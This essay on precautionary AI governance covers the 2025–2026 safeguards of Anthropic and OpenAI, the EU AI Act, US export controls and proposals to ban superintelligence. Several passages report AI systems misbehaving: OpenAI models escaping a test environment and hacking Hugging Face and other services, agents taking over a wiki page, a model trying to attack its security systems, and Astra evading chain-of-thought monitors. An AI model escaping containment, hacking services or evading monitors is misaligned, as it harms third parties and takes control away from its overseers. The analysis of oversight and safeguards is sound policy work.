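### Safeguards against dangers nobody had ruled out

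In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models. The company feared that someone might use the model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it had not established that the model could give such help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy required stronger safeguards for a model that crossed a danger threshold and for one that the company hadn't yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not yet show it for Opus 4.

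This reverses the burden of proof inside a company, because staff have to show that a model is safe enough to go without the safeguards. The safeguards include programs called classifiers, which scan users' requests and the model's answers and block a small class of weapons-related information. They aren't meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. If the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and a thief could copy only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 100 days.

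The decision easily passes Steel's tests of proportionality. The safeguards create no danger comparable to the one they address, and the company could remove them if later tests showed that the model did not need them. Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate and acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions. It is much harder to find out whether the classifiers have prevented an attack, because there would be no record of an attack that never happened.

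OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as able to give novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, the company had no "definitive evidence" of this and was taking "a precautionary approach". It used almost the same words about GPT-5. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be, and admitted that its assessments rested on assumptions that are hard to test. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thought releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

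The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praised this classification in *Risky Business* as a model for other developers. A review, *ChatGPT Agent*, objects that OpenAI's security standard is so vague that outsiders can hardly check whether the company meets it. Both seem right, because OpenAI required little evidence before acting, as precaution calls for, but the public had to trust that the remedy was in place.

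These decisions also cost the companies little, since they could still sell the models. The decisions don't show what either company would do if a precaution required it to give up a product or fall behind a rival.

### What the companies promise now

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026.

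Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI that can do AI research. But it wrote that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Any company with a "cannot rule out" rule will probably have this problem. As models get better and tests get too easy for them, the company will be unable to rule out the danger for any new model. The rule will then apply every time, and how cautious the company is will depend entirely on the remedy the rule requires.

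Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company doesn't commit to following those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in certain situations, and defines such a model as one that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or would help to double the pace of AI progress.

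- If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

This applies the consistency test, because pausing also has dangers. But every company can truthfully say that its own share of the risk is small compared with everyone else's. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve any decision to go ahead in which this reasoning plays a major part. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

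According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk.

Anthropic's new policy comes closer than the old one to counting how risk adds up over time. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models, estimates their overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. But each report covers only the models in use on a certain date, and the policy sets no limit on the total risk over time.

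OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy European and Californian rules. For each model, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and records the conditions that might invalidate its reasons. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. The only numerical standard for severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Thirty incidents with 40 deaths each would kill 1,200 people without any of them reaching the 50-death figure. The definition allows for other harms, but the numerical standard suits a sudden disaster much better than the slow accumulation of harm that worries Kasirzadeh.

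### Models that companies held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, citing a large increase in the model's capabilities. It gave access only to a limited set of partners, who would use the model to defend computer systems. An outside summary of the company's safety document, *Overview*, reports that the model succeeded in 84 percent of attempts on a test of attacks against the Firefox browser, compared with 15 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports that Anthropic withheld the model because of its cyber capabilities, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this.

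Anthropic therefore took its most restrictive precaution up to then on its own judgment, not because its written rule required it. It also had much better evidence for this precaution than for its 2025 safeguards. The company knew that the model could break into software and was unsure mainly about who would use the model and how. Giving defenders early access fits the advice in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, because they could repair flaws before attackers got a similar tool. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and committed $100 million worth of free use to the program.

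Anthropic released its next model in two forms. It offered the public Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave a small number of trusted partners access to Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards. The public got most of the benefit immediately, but this meant relying on the safeguards.

OpenAI went further and paused some of its training after its models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models the company planned to release. *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging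 Face Breach* (eWeek) notes that the slowdown was targeted and that most product work continued.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model that had taken no part in the hack. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1, further tests had convinced the company that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI released the model two days later but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

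Astra is a rare case in which later evidence confirmed a precautionary classification by OpenAI. The wait was short, with 27 days between the first announcement and the release.

OpenAI's safeguards improved in that time, but its own figures show they still have limits. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model, someone making ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that may catch those that get past the model. In another test, researchers checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of cases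 and Astra in none, though Astra might still do so at a rate too low for the test to detect.

One of Astra's results was worse than its predecessor's. OpenAI's monitors read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at controlling what it writes there, and can sometimes evade the monitors when researchers instruct it to. Anyone judging Astra alone could reasonably decide that better behavior outweighs weaker monitoring. But if every new model is a little harder to monitor, the company will eventually lose a safeguard it relies on heavily, and no single release will be the obvious place to stop.

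The burden of these measures is only partly known. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the work it covers. If that work made up 40 percent of a company's computing, monitoring would add about 8 percent to the total. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research without giving a figure. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not including lost research time. OpenAI expected the new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems, but didn't estimate how often.

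Outsiders also have to trust the company to report its failures. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company hadn't disclosed the incident.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to look for danger in some of their AI models instead of leaving that decision to them. The requirement covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

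This is precautionary in substance, because the amount of computing triggers the duties and a regulator needs no evidence that a particular model is dangerous. The duties are correspondingly mild and are mostly the evidence-producing rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. The Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which experts completed in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter explicitly invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess.

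The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Because enforcement is recent, there is little evidence yet on whether the rules have prevented harm or slowed useful products.

OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet the code. The companies' voluntary policies in turn served as a foundation for the European law and for laws in California and New York, according to GovAI. This gave lawmakers something practical to start from, but it also let the companies' ideas about acceptable risk shape the rules meant to restrain them. Under the code, developers still largely choose their own risk levels and the criteria for accepting them. They also justify the risk of each model separately, so the code doesn't limit the total risk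 from a series of models.

The Hugging Face hack exposed another gap. It happened during testing, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* asked California to amend its law on advanced AI so that developers must monitor their models during training and evaluation. Companies rarely ask for stricter rules, although this one would also impose on rivals a burden that OpenAI had already accepted.

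### Washington in June 2026

An American executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. As written, the order is a modest way to build risk-assessment capacity. It does not require evidence that a model is dangerous, and the wait is short even by the standards of AI, since the length of task that models can complete grows by about a fifth in 30 days at the pace METR measured. But because the framework is voluntary, it would give officials no power to stop a release if they found a serious danger.

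Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to exercise that power instead. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign citizens on the company's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic disabled both for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports. The department ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

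The remedy was drastic because it removed two models from the market worldwide, including one that already had safeguards for public use. It is harder to judge whether it was precautionary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government hadn't made the order public, and that Anthropic described it as citing "national security authorities". Outsiders therefore could not compare the evidence with the remedy. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not identify the changes or assurances that had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions by the end of the month.

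The rule's aim may not have been precaution. It restricted access by nationality, whereas a rule meant to prevent cyberattacks would normally cover American criminals as well as foreign ones. Restricting access this way suits a government that wants to keep a strategic advantage. But the department already had the power to impose export controls, so officials who were mainly worried about misuse might have used them anyway.

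The European Commission's 2000 guidelines would have required officials to evaluate the science and weigh the costs first. The Commerce Department may have done some of this in private. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

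Lawfare's analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, partly because OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A secret system can still prevent harm, but companies can't tell what they must prove, and researchers can't use its decisions to learn which restrictions work.

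### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Some campaigners want a rule to stop development before any dangerous model exists. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

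The signatories are concerned about harms that include human extinction, and they require little evidence of its probability. Their proposal reverses the burden of proof, since developers would have to persuade both scientists and the public before starting. It also avoids the problem of judging one model at a time, because it applies to the whole project.

The condition for lifting the ban is less demanding than Kaivanto's "super-strong" version of the principle, which requires science to show that no damage will occur. Scientists can agree that a risk is acceptable without agreeing that it is zero. But it is hard to see how they would reach a consensus about a system that nobody is allowed to build. They could study weaker systems, but evidence that those are safe might not carry over to stronger ones. Someone would also have to decide which scientists count and how many must agree. If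 one expert in five believed that superintelligence could never be safe, a rule requiring 90 percent agreement would make the ban permanent.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. Congress has not passed it.

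To the extent that the bill bans such systems outright, it goes further than reversing the burden of proof, because a developer couldn't get permission by showing that a system was safe. The list of precursors is the bill's most contested part. It makes sense as a safety margin, since officials who waited for superintelligence might act too late. But the further the margin extends, the more systems it covers that are useful and harmless, and Reason complains in the title of its article that it already covers existing ones. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would leave most present uses of AI alone, though someone would have to distinguish building better AI from ordinary programming, much of which AI already does at the leading companies.

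### Slowing down together

After the Hugging Face hack, several leading safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Forlini reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August 2026 it was important to start building tools for this "across labs and across countries". On September 1, OpenAI wrote that the coming stage of AI required a willingness to slow down when protections were not good enough.

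The main argument against one developer slowing down alone, which appears in Anthropic's policy, is that careless rivals would take the lead. This argument doesn't apply to an agreement that binds all the leading developers, so it supports coordination more than going at full speed. But an agreement needs something to measure, and the companies disagree about what that should be.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. This is a precautionary rule that puts the burden of proof on the company, and it would apply to every later model as well as the next one.

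The yardstick they suggested, which came from Pachocki, is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower scores. Developers can calculate it quickly from any sample of text, without expert graders or long tests.

Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For example, two models might predict text equally well even though one had also learned by trial and error to break into computers. A limit on perplexity would apply equally to both, and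 a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's objection is strong, and it applies to some degree to any single measure of capability, because danger also depends on how a model behaves, who can use it and whether people can monitor it. Astra had more dangerous skills than its predecessor, obeyed restrictions more reliably and was harder to monitor, and no single score could show all three changes. A limit on perplexity could still be useful if reaching it required a company to run fuller tests. Outside assessors would need the results of those tests, and enough access to check them, to decide whether the company may go past the limit.
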